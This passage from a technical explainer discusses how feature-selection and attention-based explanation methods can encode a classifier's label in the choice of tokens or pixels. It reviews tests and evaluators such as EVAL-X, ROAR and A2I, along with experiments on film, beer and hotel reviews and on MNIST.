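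If the query encoder classifies 89% of new reviews correctly, the same assumption gives A about 61% of the weight in positive test reviews and 8% in negative ones. This difference would disappear on new reviews only if the code generalised much worse than an ordinary classifier. Ruling that out would require a measurement.

The table also describes only the selector. A combinatorial shortcut requires the predictor to use the information in the mask, which the attention weights do not show directly. They do provide good indirect evidence, because the attention layer and the query encoder receive their training signal only through the predictor's output. If the predictor had responded the same way to all four letters, that signal would not have favored shifting weight among them according to class. A direct test would apply the weights from a positive review to the tokens of a negative one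 and check whether the prediction changes to "positive".

### Controls that would settle the reading

The simplest control is to compute the query from the first five words only. The selector would then have no information about the review that the predictor could not also get from those words. If the class difference in attention to the letters disappeared, the original result would mainly be a response to the predictor's limited input. If it remained, training would favour the code even when it conveys nothing extra, which would be a much more serious problem for ordinary attention models.

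The opposite control leaves the query unchanged and lets the model attend to every word. If attention were split evenly, the four letters would get only 1.7% of the weight in a review of average length, so a large weight on them that varied by class would be surprising. This control is also the closest to how an ordinary classifier works, since few real systems restrict attention to the opening words.

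A third variant would replace A, B, C and D with four copies of one letter. With sum pooling, the copies would act as a single default token, while an RCNN could still distinguish them by position. Comparing the two encoders would show how much the code depends on distinct tokens, which matters because real padding consists of many identical tokens.

Bai and colleagues retrained the networks with methods meant to stop the predictor from learning the code, and the class differences on the letters shrank. This supports their account of the cause. However, the retrained networks had the same nine positions and the same query, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the design from a general tendency of attention.

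### Related tests since 2020

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the four-letter experiment or any of the controls above. The most similar experiment is a test with artificial data by Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*. Each input is a "mosaic" of several segments. One segment, the foreground, determines the label, and the others are background drawn from a distribution unrelated to the label. The researchers know which segment is the foreground but don't give the network this information, so they can count how often attention picks the right one.

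In the attention layer, a "focus network" scores each segment by itself, without a query that summarises the whole input. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and a classifier receives the weighted sum of the segments. In one experiment with three classes, nine segments per mosaic and 200 training examples, the trained model classified every mosaic correctly but scored the foreground highest in only about 67% of them. The focus network had in effect treated the foreground of one class as background.

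For example, suppose background segments score 0, the foregrounds of classes 1 and 3 score 5, and the foreground of class 2 scores −3. In a mosaic of class 1 or 3, the foreground gets about 95% of the attention weight. In a mosaic of class 2, it gets less than 1%, so the classifier receives little more than an average of eight background segments. No single background segment carries information about the label, but the classifier can learn to predict class 2 when its input looks like background. The RCNN models may have identified positive reviews in a similar way, by the absence of the signal for negative ones.

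This result partly addresses the objection to the five-word limit. The attention layer of Pandey and colleagues could reach every segment, including the one that determined the label, and a simple solution existed that would have been perfectly accurate and always focused on the foreground. Training still did not find that solution. However, their segments were points in two dimensions, both parts of the network were linear, and the training set was tiny. In their second example, the model also reached full accuracy with about 67% correct focus, but its linear focus network was too simple to separate foreground from background.

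Pandey and colleagues also measured attention in a realistic image-captioning model, and the results were more favourable. When the model wrote a word such as "dog", they compared its attention over 196 patches of the photograph with a box that people had drawn around the dog. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.43 when they kept only the 20 most heavily weighted patches and 0.24 for 20 patches chosen at random. The model was not trained on the boxes. This shows that jointly trained attention can favour the relevant part of an input when that part is available, although it does not exclude a code in the attention weights.

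*Hide&Seek*, the August 2026 paper by Ellinson and colleagues, tests hard selection on synthetic data, credit records, handwritten digits and gene measurements. Some of its synthetic tasks contain a "switch" feature that determines which other features matter, as temperature does in the paper's café example. Methods prone to leaking information through the selection often fail to select the switch, whereas the paper's own method selects it with high accuracy. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also uses film reviews, but with shortcuts placed in the data. It scores each word by multiplying the attention it receives by the label information in its vector. In the four-letter network, such a score might correctly identify "A" as a source of the positive verdict, but it would not show which words of the review led the selector to choose "A".

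## Measuring how much the attention pattern reveals

The easiest way to check for a code is to add up the attention on default tokens. In the film-review experiment by Bai and colleagues, these tokens received an average of 80.9% of the attention over the two classes with sum pooling and 51.1% with the RCNN. Both figures are high, but this attention does not encode the label if it is divided among the default tokens the same way in every review.

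A low mass, on the other hand, can carry one. Suppose a classifier gives A 5% of the weight in positive reviews and B 5% in negative ones, and always spreads the other 95% over the words in the same way. The mass is only 5%, yet anyone who sees the weights can tell the classes apart every time. The predictor may be able to do so too. If v_A and v_B are 20 times as long as the average value of the words, a weight of 5% contributes about as much to the pooled sum as all the words together. (Some researchers therefore multiply each weight by the length of its value vector before they compare positions.)

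### Class difference in attention

It is more informative to compare the average weights in the two classes. A standard measure for this is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |āᵢ(positive) − āᵢ(negative)|

Here āᵢ is the average weight at position i in one class. The distance is 0 if the averages are the same for both classes, and 1 if no position gets weight in both.

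Bai and colleagues do not calculate this distance, but it follows from the averages they published. They give no separate figures for the five words, so the calculation here treats the words as one position. The terms are for A, B, C, D and the words, in that order:

- Sum pooling: ½ (0.679 + 0.365 + 0.383 + 0.183 + 0.252) = 0.931
- RCNN: ½ (0.148 + 0.200 + 0.503 + 0.127 + 0.682) = 0.830

These distances determine how often an observer can guess a review's label from a single position. The review is picked at random, with both classes equally likely, and the position is drawn with probability equal to its attention weight. An observer who knows each class's average attention weights and learns only which position was drawn can guess the label correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 96.6% for pooling and 91.5% for the RCNN.

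An observer who sees all the weights can do at least as well, since they could draw a position themselves. Both percentages are therefore lower bounds on how well the full set of weights predicts the label. Treating the five words as one position and averaging over ten runs that may not all have used the same code can each only lower the distance. However, the averages come from training reviews, and the figures for new reviews would probably be lower.

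The bound can also be far too low, as these invented patterns show:

| Attention weights | Mass on A and B | Class difference | Correct guesses from one drawn position | Correct guesses from all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% on A and 45% on B in every review | 90% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% on A in positive reviews, 5% on B in negative ones | 5% | 5% | 52.5% | 100% |
| All on A or all on B, at random, in positive reviews; half on each in negative ones | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

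In the last pattern, A and B each average 50% in both classes, so the code doesn't show up in the averages. A small neural network could use this code, but a linear readout after sum pooling couldn't, because the negative reviews lie halfway between the two kinds of positive ones.

Attention can also differ between classes when the model isn't using a code. If positive reviews tend to open with the verdict and negative ones to end with it, an attention layer that highlights verdicts will favour different positions in the two classes. Shorter reviews have more padding, and the model may give that padding more weight, so if negative reviews are shorter, the weight on padding will be correlated with the label. Such explanations are harder to find for a difference in attention to four letters that appear in every review.

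### A classifier that sees only the mask

A separate classifier that receives the mask but none of the tokens can find patterns that don't show up in averages. It estimates P(Y | M), the probability of the label given the mask. Bai and colleagues train such a classifier alongside the attention layer, as part of a method for preventing codes. They warn that it may need careful tuning, because P(Y | M) keeps changing while the attention layer learns. Someone measuring a finished model can avoid this problem by freezing the model, then training the classifier on some of its masks and testing it on the rest. Testing on separate masks matters because a selector that keeps ten of 400 positions may never produce the same mask twice, and a large classifier could memorise the masks it trained on.

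The classifier's loss on the test masks gives a lower bound on how much information the masks carry about the label. With two equally common classes, the label has one bit of uncertainty, so if the average loss is 0.3 bits, the masks carry at least 0.7 bits about the label. A high loss doesn't show that the masks carry little information, since a better classifier might find a pattern that this one missed.

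A low loss doesn't prove that there is a code, either. In Ellinson and colleagues' café example, a good selector could show the temperature every day, plus sales of either hot chocolate or iced drinks, whichever matter in that weather. If the café earns more on warm days, the mask helps predict profit, because it includes iced drinks only on warm days. But the temperature is already visible, so the choice of sales figure adds no information.

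The classifier may also detect differences that the predictor cannot. For example, it can identify which of several identical padding tokens received the weight, while a predictor that uses sum pooling can't.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) uses mutual information to describe how a mask inflates the apparent quality of an explanation. Let C be the class, M the mask and X′ the masked input. Then

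I(X′; C) = I(X′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | X′)

The left-hand side is everything the masked input reveals about the class. On the right, the first term is what the content adds once the mask is known, the second is what the mask reveals by itself, and the last is what the mask still adds once the masked input is known. If the filler makes the gaps obvious, as padding tokens usually do, the masked input determines the mask and the last term is zero. The paper treats this as the worst case. For a selector that shows only A in positive reviews and only B in negative ones, the first and last terms are 0 bits and the second is 1 bit, so the mask supplies all the information. The formula doesn't settle the café case, because the second term includes information that the visible temperature also provides.

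### Post-hoc accuracy and retraining

Another approach is to give the selected words to a different model. If the words are informative, a model that never learned the selector's code should be able to classify the text from them.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X with post-hoc accuracy, which is measured by feeding the selected parts back to the original classifier. Bai and colleagues fill the gaps with padding in texts and with average pixel values in images. The original classifier was trained without the selector, so it could not have learned the code.

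The classifier may never have been trained on reviews with all but ten words replaced by padding, and its output on such an input may have little to do with those ten words. Suppose it outputs "positive" when the input is all padding. A selector could then pick padding for every review that the classifier labels positive, and words like "dreadful" for the rest. Post-hoc accuracy could be perfect even though the explanations for the positive predictions would contain only padding.

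*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that a score based on partial texts need not reflect how a classifier handles whole ones. The researchers tested *comprehensiveness*, which measures how much deleting the highlighted words lowers a classifier's confidence. They added a detector that recognises partial reviews and changes the classifier's confidence only for those. The score for attention-based highlights on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the F1 score on whole reviews stayed at 92.4. Even randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than every method they tested on the unmodified classifier. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a detector.

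In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest from every example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. A variant keeps only the highest-ranked features. The new model is trained on inputs with gaps, so they are no longer unfamiliar, but it can learn the code from the gaps' locations. Jethani and colleagues point out that an evaluation should prevent this.

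A code distorts the results of the two versions of ROAR in opposite directions. If a selector reduces every positive review to the token A and every negative one to the token B, a model trained on the remaining tokens will be nearly perfect, so the explanations look excellent. If ROAR instead deletes A from the positive reviews and B from the negative ones, the location of the gap reveals the label, so accuracy stays high, as if the deleted tokens had not mattered.

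*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) found evidence of this leak in artificial data whose labels follow logical formulas, which makes it possible to calculate how well the inputs left after masking can predict the label. Retrained models were considerably more accurate than those inputs alone would allow. The paper concludes that the mask must have supplied the extra information, and that this could happen with saliency methods in general, not only when a selector trains with its own predictor.

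For images, a procedure called ROAD fills the gaps with a noisy blend of nearby pixels instead of a fixed colour, which makes the shape of the removed region less obvious. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this relies on properties of images and does not work for other data. There is no comparable way to blend the neighbours of a missing word. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAD shares another weakness with ROAR, which is that its scores can change when someone processes the importance scores further without using information about the model.

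Image researchers still take the leak seriously. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD scores alongside the usual pixel insertion and deletion tests, because the shape of the removed pixels can leak information in those tests. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses models with a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular output. It replaces the highlighted parts of an image with the same parts of a clean copy instead of leaving them blank. The paper says this leaves at most a negligible leak.

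### An evaluator trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' solution, EVAL-X, also trains a new model on inputs with gaps, but chooses the gaps at random. Training maximises

E_{x,y} E_r [ log q(y | m(x, r)) ], with each rⱼ drawn from Bernoulli(0.5)

Here q is the evaluator, and r contains a coin flip for each feature. The function m keeps the features whose flip came up 1 and replaces the others with a mask token that never occurs in the data.

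The coin flips don't depend on the input, so the gaps reveal nothing about the label. With D features there are 2ᴰ possible subsets, all equally likely, and the objective is an average over them. For each subset R, the evaluator's best prediction is the true probability P(y | x_R), which it learns given enough data and flexibility.

Testing a selector means giving its selections on new examples to both its own predictor and the evaluator. The predictor has learned to predict the label from both the selected values and the fact that the selector chose them, while the evaluator has learned to predict it from the values alone. If both are well trained, any gap in their performance comes from what the choice of values reveals about the label. For the selector that shows only A or B, the predictor is always right and the evaluator is right half the time. When L2X selects one pixel per handwritten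 digit, accuracy is 96.0% with its own predictor and 11.4% with EVAL-X.

A gap can also mean that the evaluator is poor. Jethani and colleagues checked for this on artificial data with 11 features, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. They compared AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On the first dataset, L2X scored 0.742 with EVAL-X and 0.759 with the separate models, while INVASE, a similar method, scored 0.740 and 0.767. EVAL-X gave both methods slightly low scores and ranked them in the opposite order from the separate models, so small differences in its scores do not give a reliable ranking.

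Longer inputs are harder to evaluate this way. For a review with 400 positions, the coin flips keep about 200, with a standard deviation of 10. Reviews with only ten words left would almost never appear in training, so a low score on ten-word selections might partly reflect the unfamiliarity that EVAL-X is meant to remove. The evaluator in *Don't be fooled* can train with any distribution of random masks, as long as every subset has some chance of appearing. One could therefore train it on many small subsets and check whether the gap shrinks.

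*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* also shows how to cheat EVAL-X. The researchers built explanations using only a classifier's predicted label, by picking the words in each review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X's accuracy was 61.5% with one such word, 83.7% with ten, and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. The researchers counted only a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so the explanations with ten and 100 words passed.

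This trick can't use default tokens, which are equally common in both classes. In a second trick from the same paper, someone with access to the evaluator searches each review for a token that makes the evaluator give the desired label. Default tokens could be a problem here. Suppose a nearly perfect evaluator gives a 50.1% chance of a positive review for A and 49.9% for B. Its accuracy on the code with A and B is 100%, because accuracy depends only on which label is more likely. Its average loss is still 0.69, the same as for guessing, while the loss of the selector's own predictor is close to zero. Comparing losses is therefore safer than comparing accuracies.

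### Formal tests for encoding

Puli and colleagues define an explanation as encoding if its choice of features adds information about the label beyond what the features' values reveal. They set two standards for a score that ranks explanations. A *weak detector* never gives its highest possible score to an encoding explanation, and a *strong detector* ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

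They test existing scores on a small example with three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals a 90% of the time if c is 1, and b 90% of the time if c is 0. A selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. It never shows c, but its choice reveals c, so the explanation is encoding. The following table gives the scores of this selector and two others, calculated for a perfect predictor and a perfect evaluator.

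| Selector shows | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X | Loss, own predictor | Loss, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c (encoding) | 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| always c | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| c, plus a or b depending on c | 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the evaluator receives only a, c could still be 0, which would make a irrelevant. The evaluator therefore assigns a 70% probability to the label being equal to a, while the selector's own predictor assigns 90%. Both predict the same label and are equally accurate, so the code is detectable only from the loss.

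As Puli and colleagues formulate it, ROAR gives a high score if a model can't predict the label from the features the selector left out. In this example, the first selector always removes the one feature that matters given c, and the remaining features don't help predict the label. ROAR therefore gives an encoding explanation the best possible score, so it is not even a weak detector of encoding.

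EVAL-X is a weak detector. Its score is highest when the selected values predict the label as well as the full input does, and the choice of features then adds no further information about the label. But this holds only if the selector can show as many features as it needs. When it can show only one, the encoding selector in the table gets the best available EVAL-X score, beating the selector that always shows c. EVAL-X is therefore not a strong detector, and choosing short explanations by their EVAL-X score can favour one that encodes the label.

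Strong detection is a strict requirement. It ranks the selector that always shows c, which is useless for predicting the label, above one that shows the feature that determines the label nine times out of ten. That ranking makes sense for someone who wants to rule out all hidden information, even if the explanation is useless, but less so for someone who can tolerate a little hidden information to get a useful explanation.

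To measure how much an explanation encodes, Puli and colleagues define a quantity they call ENCODE-METER:

φ = E[ I(E_v ; y | x_v = a) ]

For each selection v with values a, this is the mutual information between the label and whether the selector chose v, given those values. The average is zero if and only if the explanation is not encoding. It is 0.15 bits for the encoding selector in the table and 1 bit for a selector that shows only A in positive reviews and only B in negative ones, when both classes are equally common. Puli and colleagues also develop a score called STRIPE-X and prove that it is a strong detector. They used it to find encoding in a large language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews. In practice, researchers have to estimate such quantities with trained models, since most selections from a long text occur only once, and the estimates depend on how good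 those models are.

*Don't be fooled* describes a related problem that an independent evaluator can miss. Many explanation methods produce a different explanation for each label. If such a method receives the true label, it can select the evidence for that label and leave out the rest. In the paper's example, the full discharge note implies a 55% chance that a patient will return to hospital. If the explanation leaves out "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance appears to be 80%. The remaining words suggest a higher risk, so the evaluator also predicts a higher risk.

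One test for this is whether the selected features predict the label better, on average, than the full input does. The paper proves that this can happen only if the method that selected them had access to the label. The test doesn't flag a method that uses the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, but such a method can still make the predicted label look too certain in individual cases. To prevent this, the paper recommends selecting features that keep the probabilities of all the labels close to their values for the full input, so that the explanation also includes the evidence against the prediction.

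## Labels encoded in the choice of words and pixels

Bai and colleagues added four letters to every film review so that a code would be easy to see. Ordinary inputs already contain elements that can carry a code, such as commas, colour names and single pixels. Researchers who trained networks to identify the evidence for a label had described such codes by 2019.

### The comma and the full stop

In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced a text classifier that shows which words it uses as evidence. A selector, which papers in this field call a *generator*, processes the whole text and selects which words to keep. The predictor receives only those words, called the *rationale*, and outputs the label. Training uses only the labels, without annotations marking which words count as evidence.

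Researchers usually add a penalty to keep rationales short and readable. Liu and colleagues use

Ω(M) = λ₁ | ‖M‖₁ / l − s | + λ₂ Σ | Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁ |

where M is a mask of zeros and ones over l words. The term with λ₁ pushes the share of words kept towards a target s. The term with λ₂ counts the switches between kept and removed words, so it favours unbroken phrases.

In this design, a removed word can still affect the prediction, because the selector has read it and may keep different words as a result. The design is popular partly because leaving a word out of the predictor's input seems to guarantee that the word contributes nothing to the prediction.

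*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting failure *degeneration*. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a selector that encodes the label by extracting only a comma for one class and only a full stop for the other.

The training objective doesn't discourage this. It aims to maximise the mutual information between the label Y and the rationale R, which is H(Y) − H(Y | R). Under the punctuation code, the rationale leaves no uncertainty about the label, so H(Y | R) is zero and the objective reaches its maximum. A single punctuation mark also satisfies any limit on length or on the number of phrases. Yu and colleagues therefore add a condition on Rᶜ, the words that the selector leaves out:

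H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

The leftover words must predict the label worse than the rationale does, by a margin h. The punctuation code violates this condition because "superb" and "dreadful" are among the leftover words.

Probably no one has seen a network use exactly this code. In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) attribute the finding to Yu and colleagues. But Yu and colleagues mention the punctuation marks only as an example of what a selector could do, with the full stop for positive reviews. The rationale they print from the network in question, ". looks", "no" and "no", comes from a negative review.

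### Colour words in beer reviews

Yu and colleagues tested for degeneration on reviews from BeerAdvocate, using only the sentences about a beer's appearance. They trained the 2016 design to tell high scores from low ones, and penalised rationales that contained more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. A classifier given the full text was right for 82.3% of the development reviews, compared with 76.4% for the predictor given only the rationale.

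The selector tended to extract names of colours. From a positive review that praised a beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it extracted "dark-brown/black color". Most appearance reviews begin with the colour, so a selector nearly always has a colour word available. Yu and colleagues suggest that it can use some colours for positive reviews and the rest for negative ones. The drop in accuracy would then mean that this code didn't transfer well to new reviews. A network with an added adversary, which tries to predict the label from the words that weren't selected, reached 80.4% accuracy and extracted "huge tan" and "thick lacing".

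Yu and colleagues call the colour words a clue, which seems right, because colour may be real evidence of the rating. Drinkers who like dark beers, for example, could rate their appearance more highly. To check, one could compare the share of positive reviews among all those that mention "yellow" with the share among those from which the selector extracted "yellow". If the selector uses the word as a code for the label, the two shares should differ. Yu and colleagues don't report this comparison, or the overall share of positive reviews in their experiment. In the development set that Liu and colleagues later used for beer appearance, about 76% of the reviews are positive. If the balance was similar here, 76.4% is hardly better than answering "positive" every time.

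Another experiment by Yu and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They had a separate classifier predict the label from the full text, then gave this prediction to the selector as an extra input, so the selector could pass on the label without having to work it out. The table shows the results on a balanced set of appearance reviews, with rationales of about eight words. A classifier that read the full text reached 87.1%.

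| How the words were selected | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| By a selector that reads the text | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| By a selector that also receives the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |

With the predicted label, the selected words seem to be as informative as the full text. Yet the leftover words predict the label almost as well, and better than the words left after random deletion. Some of the 85.8% may come from the gaps, since the classifier for the leftover words was trained on this selector's output and could have learned to predict the label from the gaps' positions. Either way, the selector did not remove the evidence from the text.

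Longer reviews, which cover several aspects of a beer, show the same trade-off. When the selector kept 10% of the words, giving it the predicted label raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%, but the share of selected words that were in passages people had marked as relevant fell from 86% to 68%. Storek and colleagues report that BeerAdvocate has asked for the dataset to be withdrawn, so these tests will be difficult to repeat.

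### L2X with access to the answer

Bai and colleagues made a similar change to L2X, which selects words or pixels to explain an existing classifier. They gave its selector the classifier's output along with the input. L2X's own predictor has to reproduce that output, so the selector already had the answer it was supposed to help the predictor find. The table gives the post-hoc accuracy of both versions.

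| Data | Selection | L2X | L2X given the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 10 words | 89.2% | 48.8% |
| Yelp business reviews | 5 words | 88.2% | 77.8% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 25 pixels | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Pictures of pullovers and shirts | 64 pixels | 77.3% | 85.3% |

On the film reviews, post-hoc accuracy fell to chance. In a review that Bai and colleagues print, the selector picked "and" as well as rare words such as "Aussie" and "sporadically". The network replaced these rare words, which were not in its vocabulary, with a single *unknown-word token*, so the selector had in effect chosen a token with no meaning of its own. Similar selections were frequent on Yelp. The selector also chose padding there, but Bai and colleagues report this for ordinary L2X, without access to the output. They suspect that Yelp's shorter reviews make it easier for the selector to process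 the whole text and form a code. Shorter reviews may also contain more padding to choose from.

The drop must come mainly from which ten words the selector kept. Classifiers can behave oddly on mostly blank inputs, but ordinary L2X left just as many blanks for the same classifier and scored 89.2%.

The image results were the opposite. Giving a selector the classifier's answer makes a code easier to form but doesn't guarantee one. The selector can also use the answer to find the pixels that support it, and the higher scores suggest that this happened, at least in part.

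### How selection links a word to a label

Liu and colleagues explain how such links can arise in a dataset that doesn't contain them. They treat a text as a collection of patterns, one of which is the real rationale. The others are trivial patterns, such as punctuation marks, which are statistically independent of the label, so P(Y | T) = P(Y) for any trivial pattern T.

The predictor instead learns P(Y | T, g), since it receives T only when the selector g extracts it. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and every review includes a full stop. The selector extracts the full stop from 600 positive reviews and 200 negative ones. Half of the reviews with a full stop are positive, but 75% of the extracted full stops come from positive reviews.

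Training can strengthen this link. Each update to the selector depends on both the pattern it showed and the correct label, so both affect the trained selector. Independent causes can become dependent once their common effect is fixed. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but someone who knows they matched can infer one from the other.

To find out whether a predictor relies on trivial patterns, Liu and colleagues train a second selector, the *attacker*. It reads the same texts and looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong label:

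min over θₐ of H_c(1 − Y, f_p(fₐ(X)))

Here fₐ is the attacker with parameters θₐ, f_p is the predictor, and H_c is the cross-entropy loss. The attacker can fool a predictor that has learned that a full stop means "positive" just by extracting a full stop from a negative review. This is harder when the predictor relies on "superb", because negative reviews rarely contain that word.

Their remedy, A2I, also uses the attacker to train the predictor to give each class a probability of 0.5 whenever it receives the attacker's words. The selector and predictor otherwise train as usual, and their updates alternate with the attacker's.

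A review can contain real evidence for both sides, and in that case the attacker may extract a phrase that deserves a confident prediction. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens to a truly positive phrase. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews from which the selector extracts it, and P₂ the share of negative reviews from which the attacker does. With equally many reviews in each class, the predictor's best estimate that the phrase means "positive" is

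(P₁ + ½P₂) / (P₁ + P₂)

If the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the estimate is 0.75 or more, so the predictor still classifies it correctly.

The same formula shows that A2I increases the loss from using a code but doesn't rule the code out. If the selector extracts a full stop from every positive review and the attacker extracts one from every negative review, both shares are 1 and the estimate is 0.75. The predictor would still treat the full stop as positive, but with a loss of 0.29. If the selector instead extracts a real positive phrase from every positive review, and the attacker can find it in only 20% of the negative ones, the estimate is 0.92 and the loss is 0.09. This difference in loss, which did not exist without A2I, pushes training toward the phrase.

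On the beer reviews, the attacker usually reversed the prediction of a network trained without A2I. With A2I, it succeeded about half the time, the rate expected from random guessing between two classes. Trivial patterns don't entirely explain the high success rate without A2I, because the attacker could also have used real criticism in positive reviews or real praise in negative ones.

Liu and colleagues also compared the extracted words with passages that people had marked as evidence. They measured the overlap as an F1 score, which combines the share of extracted words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the network extracted. The table gives the results for rationales of about 10% of the text.

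| Reviews | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, A2I | Overlap, standard | Overlap, A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 79.7% | 82.8% | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 82.9% | 86.3% | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer, palate | 84.7% | 86.6% | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel, location | 97.5% | 97.5% | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel, service | 97.5% | 97.0% | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 96.0% | 96.5% | 31.6 | 36.4 |

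On reviews of hotel service, accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the rationale. The standard network was right 97.5% of the time with an overlap of only 33.5, and A2I raised the overlap by 13.6 points while accuracy fell slightly. A low overlap doesn't prove that the selector encoded the label, though, because it might have extracted comments about the room that happen to correlate with good service.

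Overlap also rose in all six further tests on beer reviews, with rationales of about 20% and 30%, by 0.9 to 7.6 points. Liu and colleagues ran each text experiment with only one random seed, so a gain of 0.9 points is weak evidence by itself. The fact that overlap rose in all twelve text tests is more convincing, although the tests share data and are not independent. In two tests on graphs, averaged over five seeds, overlap rose by 3.6 and 1.4 points, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 3.8.

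Another weakness of the beer results is that almost all the annotated reviews are positive. People marked the evidence in 923 positive reviews of appearance but only 13 negative ones, and the sets for aroma and palate are almost as lopsided. A selector could extract praise from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones, and its overlap with the human annotations would barely drop.

### One pixel per digit

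Jethani and colleagues found an extreme case in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where L2X met their accuracy target by selecting only one of each image's 784 pixels. They trained on 60,000 images and tested on 10,000 more. For each explanation method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% that a network reached on whole images. For L2X, they tried six limits, from one pixel to 200.

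| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

EVAL-X, the independent evaluator, gets 11.4% for L2X. This is no better than answering "1" for every image, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test images show a 1. The score may be too low, because EVAL-X normally sees about 392 pixels during training. But even without this score, most of the 96.0% must come from the pixel's location. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a classifier that always saw the same pixel could give little more than two different answers, which would be right for about a fifth of the images.

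INVASE and BASE-X can select any number of pixels but incur a penalty for each one. Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X as a control for their own method, REAL-X. It uses joint training but is otherwise optimised in the same way. For the digits 1 and 7, BASE-X selected only a few pixels or none. Although an empty selection contains no pixels, the predictor can use it to infer which digits are likely.

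The fall for INVASE is harder to interpret. It selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation, and a selection that hardly varies can't encode much about the label. Much of the difference could be because INVASE's predictor had specialised in that set of pixels, whereas EVAL-X had to handle every possible set.

### Why the best joint solution uses at most one feature

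Jethani and colleagues also prove that a code of this kind is the best solution under some conditions. Let an input have D features and belong to one of K classes. A joint method maximises

E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s) ]

where s is the selection, m(x, s) is the masked input, q is the predictor, and R is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. Their Lemma 1 states that if the input fully determines its class and K is no larger than D, the best solution never selects more than one feature.

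The proof counts selections. The selector sees the whole input, so it can work out the class. It then needs a different selection for each class, and the number of selections with at most j features is

Σᵢ₌₀ʲ C(D, i)

For j = 1 there are D + 1 possible selections, counting the empty one, which is enough for K classes. The selector can therefore assign a feature to each class and show only that feature. The masking leaves a visible marker in place of every hidden feature, so the predictor can determine which feature remains, and from that the class, with certainty. No other solution predicts better, and any that selects more features incurs a larger penalty.

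When the input leaves some doubt about the class, the selector has to convey a probability for each class. Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to this case by treating each selection as an index into a list of predictions. A selector that picks at most two of 784 pixels can make 307,721 different selections, enough to give each of the 70,000 MNIST images its own prediction.

Lemma 1 assumes that the selector and predictor can represent any function and that training finds the best solution. INVASE evidently fell well short of that on MNIST. Awkwardly, the lemma still implies that better optimisation moves a joint method closer to a pure code.

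### Features that decide which other features matter

Lemma 2 concerns data in which one feature determines which others are relevant, as temperature does in the café example. Jethani and colleagues call such a feature a *control flow feature*. Their example is troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart damage. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal troponin level means that doctors should use heart imaging to judge the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explanation should therefore mention troponin for every patient.

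A joint method has a reason to leave out the control feature, troponin, when each branch of the decision uses a different set of features. The selector can show only the imaging result for one patient and only the X-ray for another. The predictor infers the troponin level from which test it received and applies the right rule. It predicts as well as it would with troponin, and the selector avoids the penalty for one feature. The proof shows that omitting the control feature is better than including it, but it compares only these two options, and a pure label code might do better than both.

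The argument depends on the branches using different features. If both used the X-ray but interpreted it in opposite ways, showing the X-ray would not reveal which rule applied.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 random features, where the sign of the eleventh controls which of the other ten determine the label. The table shows how often each method selected the eleventh feature.

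| Dataset | REAL-X | BASE-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 35.0% | 41.1% | 24.3% |
| Second | 100% | 24.5% | 47.2% | 31.2% |
| Third | 100% | 27.2% | 37.6% | 61.5% |

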